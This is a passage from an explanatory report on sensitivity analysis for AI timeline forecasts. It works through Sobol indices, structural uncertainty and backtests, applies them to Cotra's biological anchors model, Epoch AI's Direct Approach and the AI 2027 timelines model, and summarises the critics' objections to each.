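### Changing one input at a time

The most familiar kind of sensitivity analysis changes one input while the others stay at their central values. Moving each input by one standard deviation in the worked example gives these results:

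| Input changed | Wait (years) |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.5 to 5.9 |
| Spending | 5.2 to 6.3 |
| Algorithms | 4.8 to 7.0 |
| Requirement | 3.8 to 7.6 |

The table is easy to make and to read, and here it ranks the inputs correctly. But it makes a bad outcome look like a wait of 7.6 years, when the wait is 11.1 years if all four inputs are one standard deviation worse than expected. Adding up the four separate delays gives only 9.7 years. The other 1.4 years come from interaction between the inputs, because each extra order of magnitude in the requirement takes longer when growth is slow.

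With four independent normal inputs, at least two are more than one standard deviation from their central values in 38% of draws. One-at-a-time analysis misses these cases because it moves only one input away from its central value.

Saltelli and colleagues explain the problem with a geometric argument from an earlier paper, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If each input is one dimension of a cube, with the central values in the middle, moving one input at a time reaches the centers of the cube's faces but never its corners. All the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube for three inputs, but only 0.25% for ten. With ten inputs, one-at-a-time analysis therefore misses the 99.75% of possible combinations outside the sphere, and most of those inside it, since it tests only points on a few lines through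 the sphere.

How much this matters depends on the model. In a linear model, where each input adds a fixed amount to the answer regardless of the others, one-at-a-time analysis misses nothing. The formula T = D/g is nonlinear but smooth, so the analysis still describes it fairly well. The analysis is more likely to mislead in models with ceilings and thresholds. Suppose spending stops growing at some point six to nine years from now, after which effective compute grows only 4.5x a year. For a gap of 6, the wait ends after 5.7 years, before any ceiling is reached, so a one-at-a-time analysis around that central case would show the ceiling to be irrelevant. But if the gap is 10, the wait is 11.7 years with a ceiling after six years and 9.8 years with a ceiling after nine.

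Saltelli and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited papers they examined failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly. Only 7% of the papers used a clearly linear model. They suspect that one-at-a-time analysis persists partly because it is intuitive and partly because changing many inputs together often makes a model crash or malfunction. They consider the crashes a benefit because varying all the inputs at once usually reveals errors in the model.

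### Dividing up the variance

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and then asks how much each contributed to the spread of the answers. The best-known measure is the first-order Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

S_i = Var(E[Y|X_i])/Var(Y)

Y is the answer, X_i is one input, and E[Y|X_i] is the average answer when X_i is fixed and the other inputs vary. The input is important if this average changes a lot with X_i. When the inputs are independent, S_i is also the share of the variance in Y that researchers could expect to remove by learning X_i exactly. The shares of variance for the three drivers in the first table are Sobol indices for the growth rate.

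A case with only four possible outcomes shows how the calculation works. Let the gap be either 4 or 8 and algorithmic growth either 1.9x or 4.8x a year, with every combination equally likely. Hardware and spending stay at their central values. The waits in years are:

| | Gap of 4 | Gap of 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms at 1.9x | 4.7 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Algorithms at 4.8x | 3.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
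| Average | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

The variance of the four waits is 5.31. The column averages, 3.9 and 7.9, have a variance of 3.90, so the index for the gap is 3.90/5.31, or 73%. The row averages have a variance of 1.27, so the index for algorithms is 24%. The remaining 3% is the interaction between the gap and algorithms.

Interactions become much larger when the output is a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a policymaker only wants to know whether the wait will exceed eight years. It does in just one of the four cases, when the gap is large and algorithmic progress is slow. The gap and algorithmic progress each account for a third of the variance in this answer, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third. Learning the size of the gap would therefore reduce uncertainty about the answer much less than its 73% share of the variance in years suggests.

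Tadepalli's model has this form, since it is used to predict whether AI research will accelerate without more compute or staff. The index for algorithmic efficiency growth is 45%, the other five inputs together account for 24%, and interactions between efficiency and the other inputs account for the remaining 31%.

To account for interactions, analysts also calculate a total-effect index, which includes an input's own effect and every interaction it takes part in. In the yes-or-no example, it is two thirds for both inputs. An input with a large first-order index is worth measuring better. Before replacing an input with a point estimate, a forecaster should check that its total-effect index is close to zero, because an input such as the spending ceiling can have little effect on its own and still matter in combination with others.

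Estimating both indices for every input usually takes N × (d + 2) model runs, where d is the number of inputs and N is often in the thousands. For T = D/g with four inputs and N = 10,000, that is 60,000 runs, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Computing time is an obstacle only for large simulations, for which analysts can fit a faster approximation and run that instead.

Sobol indices are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, because learning one input also gives information about the others and the indices no longer divide the variance neatly. The indices also depend on the ranges the forecaster chose. If the standard deviation for algorithms in the worked example were 0.05 instead of 0.20, their share of the variance in growth would fall from 79% to 19%, and spending would become the main source of uncertainty at 75%, even though the equation was the same and the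 forecaster had learned nothing new. A low index can therefore mean either that an input hardly matters or that the forecaster was overconfident about it.

### When the equation may be wrong

All these methods vary the numbers in an equation. Structural uncertainty concerns the equation itself, and the simplest way to examine it is to try several. In each of the following cases, effective compute starts out growing at about 1.05 orders of magnitude a year:

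| What happens to growth | Years to close a gap of 6 | Years to close a gap of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Each order of magnitude takes 10% less time than the one before | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Growth stays constant | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Spending stops growing after four years | 6.7 | 15.9 |

For a gap of 6, the choice of equation changes the answer by 2.3 years, slightly less than the one-standard-deviation range from uncertainty in the growth rate. For a gap of 12, it changes the answer by nine years, while the range from the growth rate is about five years. All three equations may fit the past data almost equally well, so a better measurement of today's growth rate would not settle which one to use.

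A forecaster can give each equation a probability and combine the results, but should also show each result separately. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a wide range reflects noisy data or a disagreement about how AI progress works. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasts of AI come from a small group of people who borrow one another's equations and data. Saltelli and colleagues warn against treating a collection of models as a random sample. Sarma and colleagues find that nobody outside the original teams has systematically reproduced the influential models, looked for coding errors in them or tested other assumptions.

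### Curves that reach infinity

The accelerating case in the table needs special care because it gives a date within 9.5 years for any requirement, however large. The first order of magnitude takes 0.95 years and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, so even infinitely many would take only 0.95/0.1 = 9.5 years in total.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model of how time horizons would grow for *AI 2027*, its scenario of a rapid path to superintelligence. In one version, the time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time, so the horizon became infinite after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out that this date depended on neither the starting level nor the target. Even if AI could manage only nanosecond tasks at the start and the target was tasks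 of a trillion years, the model would still forecast success before the end of 2029. The date depended heavily on the 10% reduction, yet the original model treated the 10% as certain. With a 5% reduction, the horizon would have become infinite after 90 months.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends infinite time horizons. Horizons are measured in human working time, so an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, without having infinite ability. This is a good reason not to reject every curve that reaches an infinite horizon. The argument doesn't apply to effective compute, which is a physical quantity multiplied by a finite gain. It also doesn't support any particular rate of acceleration, which determines the forecast date.

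The forecaster can check this in a minute by multiplying the requirement by a trillion and running the model again. If the date barely moves, it hardly depends on the estimates of today's level and of the requirement, so readers should ask for evidence about the acceleration instead.

### Testing a model against the past

In a backtest, the forecaster gives a model only the data available at some earlier date and compares its predictions with what happened next. Sound 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the later results.

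An error range for the average growth rate over several years can be far too narrow for the next year or two. In Epoch AI's data on AI chips, performance per dollar was rising 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then doubled yearly. Extending the earlier trend to the end of 2025 would have predicted an improvement of about 1.1x over those eighteen months, but the actual improvement was about 2.8x, a difference of 0.4 orders of magnitude. The standard deviation of 0.03 a year in the worked example would allow for a difference of only about 0.05 over the same period.

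Backtests can also expose mistakes in the code. titotal ran the AI Futures Project's model backward and found that it fitted the observed time horizons poorly. The Project traced most of the misfit to a bug. Correcting it made the accelerating curve fit much better and the exponential curve fit worse. The Project conceded that the good fit was luck, since it had not tried a backtest before publishing, and cautioned that the comparison relied on a single noisy trend. A good fit to one short series does little to distinguish between curves that diverge only later.

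The requirement is harder to test than the growth rates because AGI has not arrived, so forecasts of its date cannot yet be calibrated. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. They add that a forecaster who does well on precise questions about next year may still do badly on vague questions about the distant future. Backtesting the supply of compute is worthwhile, but success there is little evidence that the requirement is right.

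### A range that excludes the truth

Sensitivity analysis cannot correct an input range that leaves out the true value. In the worked example, algorithmic growth of 10x a year, which is Ho's best guess, lies 2.6 standard deviations above the central estimate, so fewer than one draw in 200 goes that high. If 10x is correct, more draws will only make the wrong answer more precise. With a uniform range of 2x to 4x, the simulation would never draw 10x. The Sobol indices would not reveal the problem in either case.

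Analysts can vary only some of their assumptions, and the reported uncertainty doesn't include doubt about the rest. They usually hold fixed the assumption that enough compute will produce a capable system.

The share of draws that produce an outcome is not automatically its probability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 draws, and in 49% of them AI research accelerated without more compute or staff. The numerical error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and the data are noisy and come from the past.

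Ranges can also be wrong because the people who set them want a particular result. Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest analysis may produce a range too wide to satisfy whoever asked for it, which tempts modellers to narrow the inputs until the answer looks useful. In disputes over regulation, companies tend to overstate uncertainty and regulators to understate it. The best protection is to publish each range with the evidence for it, so that someone with different interests can substitute another.

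### Reading a forecast

- Which inputs have probability distributions, and which are point estimates? A point estimate adds nothing to the stated uncertainty, even if nobody has any idea of the true value.
- Where does each range come from? Measurement error, disagreement between studies and personal judgment are all possible sources, but they deserve different amounts of trust.
- What happens to the date if spending and algorithms both grow more slowly than expected?
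- Does the simulation keep one growth rate for a whole run, or draw a new one every year? New draws each year make long forecasts look too certain.
- How many orders of magnitude separate today's supply from the requirement? The larger the gap, the more the growth rate matters.
- Does the sensitivity analysis vary the inputs together, and how much of the variance comes from interactions?
- How far does the date move under a different equation that fits the same data?
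- Does the date move when the requirement becomes a trillion times larger?
- How would the model have performed a few years ago, and has anyone outside the team reproduced it?
- Does the forecast give a median, a range and a probability that the target is never reached?

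## Would a sensitivity analysis have caught the error in the 2020 biological-anchors forecast?

Cotra's 2020 model used a very wide probability distribution for the compute requirement, but single values for the growth of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that the value for algorithmic efficiency was far too low and that a more formal sensitivity analysis could plausibly have singled it out. The model's settings are public, so readers can check roughly what such an analysis would have found.

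### Cotra's model

Cotra estimated the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, using several comparisons with biology that she called anchors. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural networks: short, medium and long horizons | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 | 65% in total |
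| Genome: a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution: the computation of all nervous systems in evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None, because all the anchors are too low | | 10% |

For the neural-network anchors, the brain-scale model's size determines how many training examples it needs. The length of each example depends on the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to judge a change to the model. Cotra's short horizons ran from one second to 17 minutes, her medium ones to 12 days and her long ones to 32 years. She considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast. Published medians for these anchors differ by up to about a factor of ten.

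For the supply, Cotra modeled each driver with a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off. Epoch AI and *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) report these settings:

| Driver | Setting | Growth factor per year | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on one run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years | 1.41x | 1% of the largest economy's output |
| Price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32x | 6 OOM |
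| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | 1.26x to 1.41x | 1 to 5 OOM, depending on the anchor |

With these settings, effective compute grows 2.4x to 2.6x a year after 2025, until the drivers approach their limits. The model's probability of transformative AI is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median year of 2052.

In her price forecast, Cotra thought a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years could come from better transistors (3x), chips designed for deep learning (6x), and cheaper production and lower margins (8x). For algorithms, she started with Hernandez and Brown's finding that the required compute halved every 16 months, and a colleague's summary of an older study, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3 years because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not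 for transformative AI.

### What happened after 2020

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can check the forecast's date yet, though its inputs are easier to check. Alexander judges the date about twenty years too late by comparing it with current forecasts, most of which fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Cotra's forecast of physical compute for 2025 seems to have been good. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that in 2022 Cotra raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. She had decided that the 2020 version assumed too weak a chip, too high a price and too low a utilization. Together, the three corrections raise the estimate by a factor of 6 to 13.5. If they explain the whole change, the 2020 version implied that a $1 billion training run in 2025 would use about 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, released in 2025,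 used about 5 × 10^26.

The errors are in the growth rates. Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. He bases this on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's takeoff model, which used data from Epoch AI. Crox's own figures, however, are about 2.5x expected and 12x actual.

The two figures for actual growth are close. Both multiply 3x for algorithms by the growth in physical compute, which Alexander puts at 3.6x and Crox at 4x or slightly more.

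The gap between the expected rates is larger. Crox's 2.5x describes Davidson's model, in which physical compute grew about 1.9x a year and algorithms about 1.25x. Alexander applies 3.6x to both Davidson and Cotra, but Cotra's long-run settings do not produce that number. Alexander also gives 3.6x as the actual growth of physical compute, so he may have confused the two rates.

Cotra's median date of 2052 supports the lower figure. Alexander puts the required increase in compute at twelve orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35. An increase that large between 2020 and 2052 requires average growth of 2.4x a year. At 3.6x, the median would have been about 2042.

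When Crox entered the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, full automation of the economy moved only from 2040 to late 2034, though Alexander also says that the model then gives AGI in 2030. Crox got to late 2028 by also cutting the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, after estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox conceded that this estimate was hard to ground in data. About half of the change in Crox's forecast therefore came from a judgment about the requirement rather than from the growth rates.

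### One bad parameter?

A simplified case shows how much the algorithmic error matters. Suppose the gap is 12 orders of magnitude and growth is steady. The table gives the wait in years, starting from either version of the expected growth rate:

| Growth rates used | If Cotra expected 3.6x | If Cotra expected 2.4x |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 21.6 | 31.6 |
| Physical compute corrected to 3.6x | 17.9 | 17.9 |
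| Algorithms corrected from 1.3x to 3x | 13.1 | 16.1 |
| Both corrected | 11.7 | 11.7 |

Algorithmic progress is the largest error in both columns. It makes up 77% of the shortfall in growth (in orders of magnitude a year) if Cotra expected 3.6x, as Alexander says, and 56% if she expected the more plausible 2.4x. Alexander claims that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to today's expectations. With his 3.6x, that correction alone brings the wait to within a year and a half of the fully corrected one. With 2.4x, the wait is still four and a half years too long, because Cotra also expected growth in physical compute to slow after 2025.

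The table leaves out the limits in Cotra's model, which change the result. Suppose algorithms can gain at most three orders of magnitude, the middle of her range, and physical compute grows 1.85x a year. Physical compute then has to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, which takes 34 years. Algorithms reach their limit after 26 years at 1.3x a year and after 6 years at 3x. Both are less than 34 years, so correcting the rate from 1.3x to 3x does not shorten the wait. With a limit of five orders of magnitude, the correction shortens it from 32 years to 26.

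Cotra would therefore have needed a higher limit as well as a faster rate to get the forecast right. Her lowest limit, one order of magnitude, already looks too low, because even at 2x a year algorithms would have gained 1.8 orders of magnitude since 2020.

### What critics said at the time

Cotra published some of the warnings herself. In a note accompanying the *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she wrote that she had not pinned down many of the inputs well. She also wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. But she thought her hardware-price forecast was the most likely to be knowably mistaken, and Alexander thinks it turned out fairly accurate. In reply to a reader, she agreed that a proper model would include wide uncertainty about algorithmic progress, and called this one of the most important directions for future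 work.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (February 2022) called for distributions for all the inputs, but mainly argued that hardware would improve more slowly than Cotra forecast. Price-performance had recently been doubling only every three to four years, and the comment gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. It was right that the forecast was too certain, but it would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction, because price-performance has since grown 49% a year, doubling about every 1.7 years.

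Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, came closer to identifying the error. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and objected that she had modeled core variables as fixed values. Alexander notes that Hobbhahn had two more years of data. Nostalgebraist's main objection was that Cotra's conclusion mostly followed from assuming that Moore's law would continue. Nostalgebraist also complained, almost in passing, that her algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and this complaint has held up better than the main objection.

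In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* brought her median forecast forward to 2040. A reader asked whether she still expected algorithmic efficiency to double every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested one year. Another commented that Hernandez and Brown had themselves measured faster progress for some Transformers and reinforcement-learning systems. By then, anyone following the debate could have known that the estimate for algorithmic efficiency was weak.

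### What the superforecasters expected

A forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022 provides an independent set of inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about existential risks, including 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good records on earlier questions. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, so Hadshar could replace Cotra's values with the superforecasters' medians:

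| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of compute needed, from algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Hadshar's figures for Cotra differ slightly from Epoch AI's. Multiplied together, the superforecasters' rates give growth of about 2x a year. With their inputs, the model's median moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and the probability that enough compute would be available by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Even with their most aggressive inputs, that probability was only 32%.

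Spending made the largest difference. Many of the superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to the current cost of a training run, whereas Cotra worked backward from what a company might eventually pay for transformative AI. By 2023, the largest run had cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, but far less than Cotra's figure of $1 billion.

The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that transformative AI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, would arrive by 2070. Even with the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave about 35%.

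The tournament also shows how hard it would have been to choose a good range for algorithmic progress. From Hadshar's figures, the superforecasters' 90% range was a halving time of about 1.5 to 3.4 years, or growth of 1.2x to 1.6x a year. Epoch AI later measured growth of 3x a year for language models, which corresponds to a halving time of 0.63 years, far outside that range. The superforecasters may still have answered their question well, because it concerned only image classification. But a modeler who used their range for transformative AI would have excluded the rate Epoch AI measured.

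Hadshar ran one sensitivity test on this input. Cotra had slowed the rates she found in narrow tasks, so Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' rate by a similar factor, lengthening the halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7. The model's output barely changed. The limits on algorithmic progress may be one reason, since a faster rate makes little difference if progress only reaches the limit sooner.

### Was the date chosen to sound reasonable?

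A commenter on Alexander's retrospective doubts that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have changed the published date, because Cotra might have adjusted other inputs, perhaps without noticing, until the result sounded respectable again. The commenter finds it suspicious that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she attributed it mainly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

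Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom with this input because only one relevant study existed. He argued that the forecast would still have been far too late if she had rounded the study's result up. The simplified case supports him. If Cotra had used the measured halving time of 16 months instead of lengthening it, algorithms would have improved 1.7x a year and the wait would have been about 24 years instead of 32, which is still nearly 13 years too long.

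The commenter answered that Cotra had shortened her forecast in 2022 by making about five changes, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. The revision shows that the model could have produced a different answer, but it is weak evidence that she steered it toward an acceptable one. That suspicion is hard to test because it could be raised about almost any forecast close to prevailing opinion.

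### Was the method mistaken?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for early warnings about AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He doubted that the anchors had any connection to the compute AI would need, and he expected researchers to find new methods that could not be modelled as a steady gain in algorithmic efficiency. He argued that if current methods were not going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably invent better ones first. Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors* (2022), notes that Yudkowsky offered few numbers but had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

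Alexander concedes that this reasoning was right to point to a date before 2050. But he thinks existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected, and that nothing since 2020 amounts to the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted. Critics of the retrospective disagree, citing reasoning models such as GPT-5, which improved greatly on GPT-4 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute.

Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a tenfold efficiency gain, which is worth about a year of progress at 10.7x per year, or 2.6 years at 2.4x. That is a large gain for a single invention, but far too small to explain a twenty-year error. Yudkowsky could answer that converting an invention into effective compute assumes what he disputes. The conversion has worked tolerably so far, but a method that made previously impossible tasks possible could not be meaningfully converted.

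David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, raises a different objection in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. He says that Cotra gave weight to several frameworks that contradict one another. Averaging several measurements of the same thing reduces error, but Cotra was averaging rival theories, and at most one of them can be right. Alexander answers complaints about the stranger anchors by saying that the high and low ones cancel out. Keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. So the stranger anchors did not cause the late date, but the fact that they cancel out is not evidence that the middle one is correct.

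The anchors can now be partly tested. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP were equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, and Grok 4 was not transformative. If compute in 2020 terms grows 10.7x a year, the largest runs would reach the short-horizon median in 2028 and the medium-horizon median around the end of 2030. If they pass both without producing transformative AI, that will be evidence for Cotra's date over her critics' dates.

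Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method on more modest grounds. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but thinks the anchors can still limit the range of plausible dates. If we treat the model's date as a soft upper bound, AI arriving earlier would not refute the model. But a bound twenty years too late is of little use to anyone deciding how soon to prepare.

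### What a formal analysis would have found

Cotra carried out a sensitivity analysis. Her conservative assumptions gave a median of about 2100, and she published a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own values. But she did not put distributions on the growth rates or divide the variance among the inputs.

The result of a sensitivity analysis would have depended on which of the two ranges available in 2020 Cotra chose for algorithmic progress. The studies she discussed gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, which correspond to growth of 1.26x to 1.9x a year. Including Hernandez and Brown's result for machine translation, which works out at 3.9x a year, would have widened the range to 1.26x to 3.9x.

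The table compares these ranges, treating each as an 80% interval. As before, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude and physical compute grows 1.85x a year. The requirement has a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude, which roughly matches a distribution that ranged from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. None of the drivers has a limit.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Median wait (years) | Chance of a wait under 15 years | Algorithms' share of the variance |
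|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x exactly | 32 | 6% | 0% |
| 1.26x to 1.9x | 26 | 11% | 17% |
| 1.26x to 3.9x | 20 | 28% | 47% |

With the narrower range, the analysis would have supported Cotra's decision to spend most of her time on the requirement. The later estimate of 3x would have been more than four standard deviations from the center, so the simulation would almost never have drawn it. With the wider range, algorithms would have mattered about as much as the requirement, and 3x would have been an ordinary draw.

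Much of the improvement in the median comes from centering the wider range on a higher value. If Cotra had kept 1.3x as her central value and only added uncertainty around it, as critics of her point estimates suggested, the median wait would have stayed at about 32 years. She would also have had to vary the limit on algorithmic progress together with the rate, since a low limit can completely hide the effect of a faster rate.

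A formal analysis would therefore probably have caught the error only if Cotra had given the translation result real weight. Doing so would have been defensible in 2020, because language models were already the leading example of progress through scale, but her instinct was to adjust the measured rates downward. Even a good analysis could only have shown her which number to investigate. Estimating it required new research. In December 2022, Epoch AI published an estimate from historical data, a halving time of 0.75 years, or about 2.5x a year. With that rate, the simplified case gives a wait of 18 years from 2020 and so a median of 2038.

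## Which assumptions move the forecasts of 2023 to 2026 most?

Since Cotra's report, most forecasters have estimated the requirement from the measured performance of AI systems rather than from comparisons with brains. Four models took this approach: Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023), the timelines model behind *AI 2027* (April 2025), its successor the AI Futures Model (December 2025), and the much smaller model that Thomas Kwa describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). The date each model forecasts depends heavily on how measured progress translates into the target capability, which the modelers mostly had to guess.

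### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's model uses a scaling law to estimate the compute at which a judge can no longer readily tell a language model's scientific writing from a scientist's. The better the language model, the more text the judge needs to tell the two apart with confidence. Epoch AI set the threshold at more text than a typical paper contains, because a language model that writes like a scientist for that long could presumably do a scientist's work.

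Two guesses connect the scaling law to the judge. One is the threshold for indistinguishable output, which is how much text the model must produce without the judge detecting it. Epoch AI's 80% interval was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 5,600 in an average paper. The other is the human slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a person needs than an ideal statistical reasoner to tell model output from human writing. Its median was 53, with a 15% chance of being below 10 and the same chance of being above 290. Epoch AI polled its staff for both distributions and called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective input.

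Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reports what happened when its researchers changed these guesses one at a time:

| Change | Median year of transformative AI |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Threshold ten times higher | 2057 |

Better judges delay the date because a model has to imitate scientists more closely to fool them.

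The scaling law explains why the effects are so large. The evidence in each token is proportional to the model's prediction error above the unavoidable minimum. If the model's text has to go undetected for ten times as long, or the judge needs only a tenth as much text to detect it, this error must fall tenfold. With the exponents Epoch AI used, 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, the error falls as compute to the power 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. A tenfold change in either guess therefore changes the compute requirement by a factor of 10^(1/0.154), or about 10^6.5, before Epoch AI's later adjustments to the distribution.

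The scaling law itself was uncertain too. In 2024 Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's original fit and found that it did not match DeepMind's data. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into a different version of the model's code, the median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

Changes that favored earlier dates had little effect, and no setting that Convergence Analysis tried gave a median before 2025. Epoch AI had already shifted probability away from requirements near 10^25 FLOP, so the median could move only a little earlier.

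Convergence Analysis did not vary the growth of spending or algorithmic efficiency, so these tests do not show that the two guesses mattered more than every other input. Epoch AI's own page gives a median of 2029 instead of 2033, and spending may partly explain the difference. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its 80% interval for spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, which more than doubles the growth rate measured in orders of magnitude per year.

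### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extended the trend in time horizons from a starting point of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. They gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth and to the accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

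Because that date does not depend on the target, the forecasters' disagreement about the target also has much less effect under the accelerating curve. At 2,000 working hours a year, Lifland's target is 80 times Jurkovic's. Before accounting for any speed-up from AI-assisted research, the accelerating curve reaches Jurkovic's target after 29 months and Lifland's after 37, a gap of eight months. An exponential curve with the same initial doubling time reaches them after 45 and 73 months, a gap of 28 months.

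A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation. The most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, probably because many runs used other curves.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal argued that the data could not justify this choice of curve. METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them almost equally well, yet one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, endorsing none of them, to show how much the forecast depends on which story one tells about the data:

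| Assumption about time horizons | Jurkovic's target | Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve with Jurkovic's parameters | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
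| Growth levels off | never | never |

The mid-2026 dates have passed without a superhuman coder, but the other curves are still hard to tell apart.

The other assumption with a large effect was the speed-up from AI-assisted research. The Project's preferred method first estimated when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then added the time needed to close several remaining gaps. Without the research speed-up, Lifland's median under this method was four years later. titotal also found that the forecasters had entered the RE-Bench date by hand, although the write-up showed a curve fitted to the scores. The Project replied that the fit had informed the forecasters' judgment, clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from its next model.

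### What the corrections changed

The bug behind the model's poor backtest was in this speed-up. Lifland had meant the part of the speed-up above 1 to grow exponentially from now until the superhuman coder arrives. The code instead applied this growth to the whole factor, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI was therefore speeding up research 3.06-fold instead of the intended 1.87-fold. Fixing this alone delayed the median by nine months. After further corrections, many of them suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median for the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

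The Project kept the accelerating curve and said it should have given the curve more weight than the original 45%. It answered the objection about the nanosecond starting point by arguing that how easily a horizon doubles should depend on what AI can already do. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to a later date. This reading is consistent and makes the starting level matter again, but it requires the forecaster to know how far along the curve AI is today, which is very hard to tell from a short, noisy series.

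titotal also objected to how the Project had used the model. titotal had no quarrel with rough models as an intellectual exercise, but thought this one had too little evidence behind it to be presented as rigorous research, and worried that people were making life decisions because of it. A graph that members of the Project had shared as evidence turned out not to come from the model at all. titotal recommended plans that would still work if the forecast was badly wrong.

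The Project answered that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who enters law school, for example, is implicitly betting that AI will not soon make the degree worthless. The Project argued that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and compared forecasting to war games about Taiwan, which help officers prepare even though no real war would follow the script.

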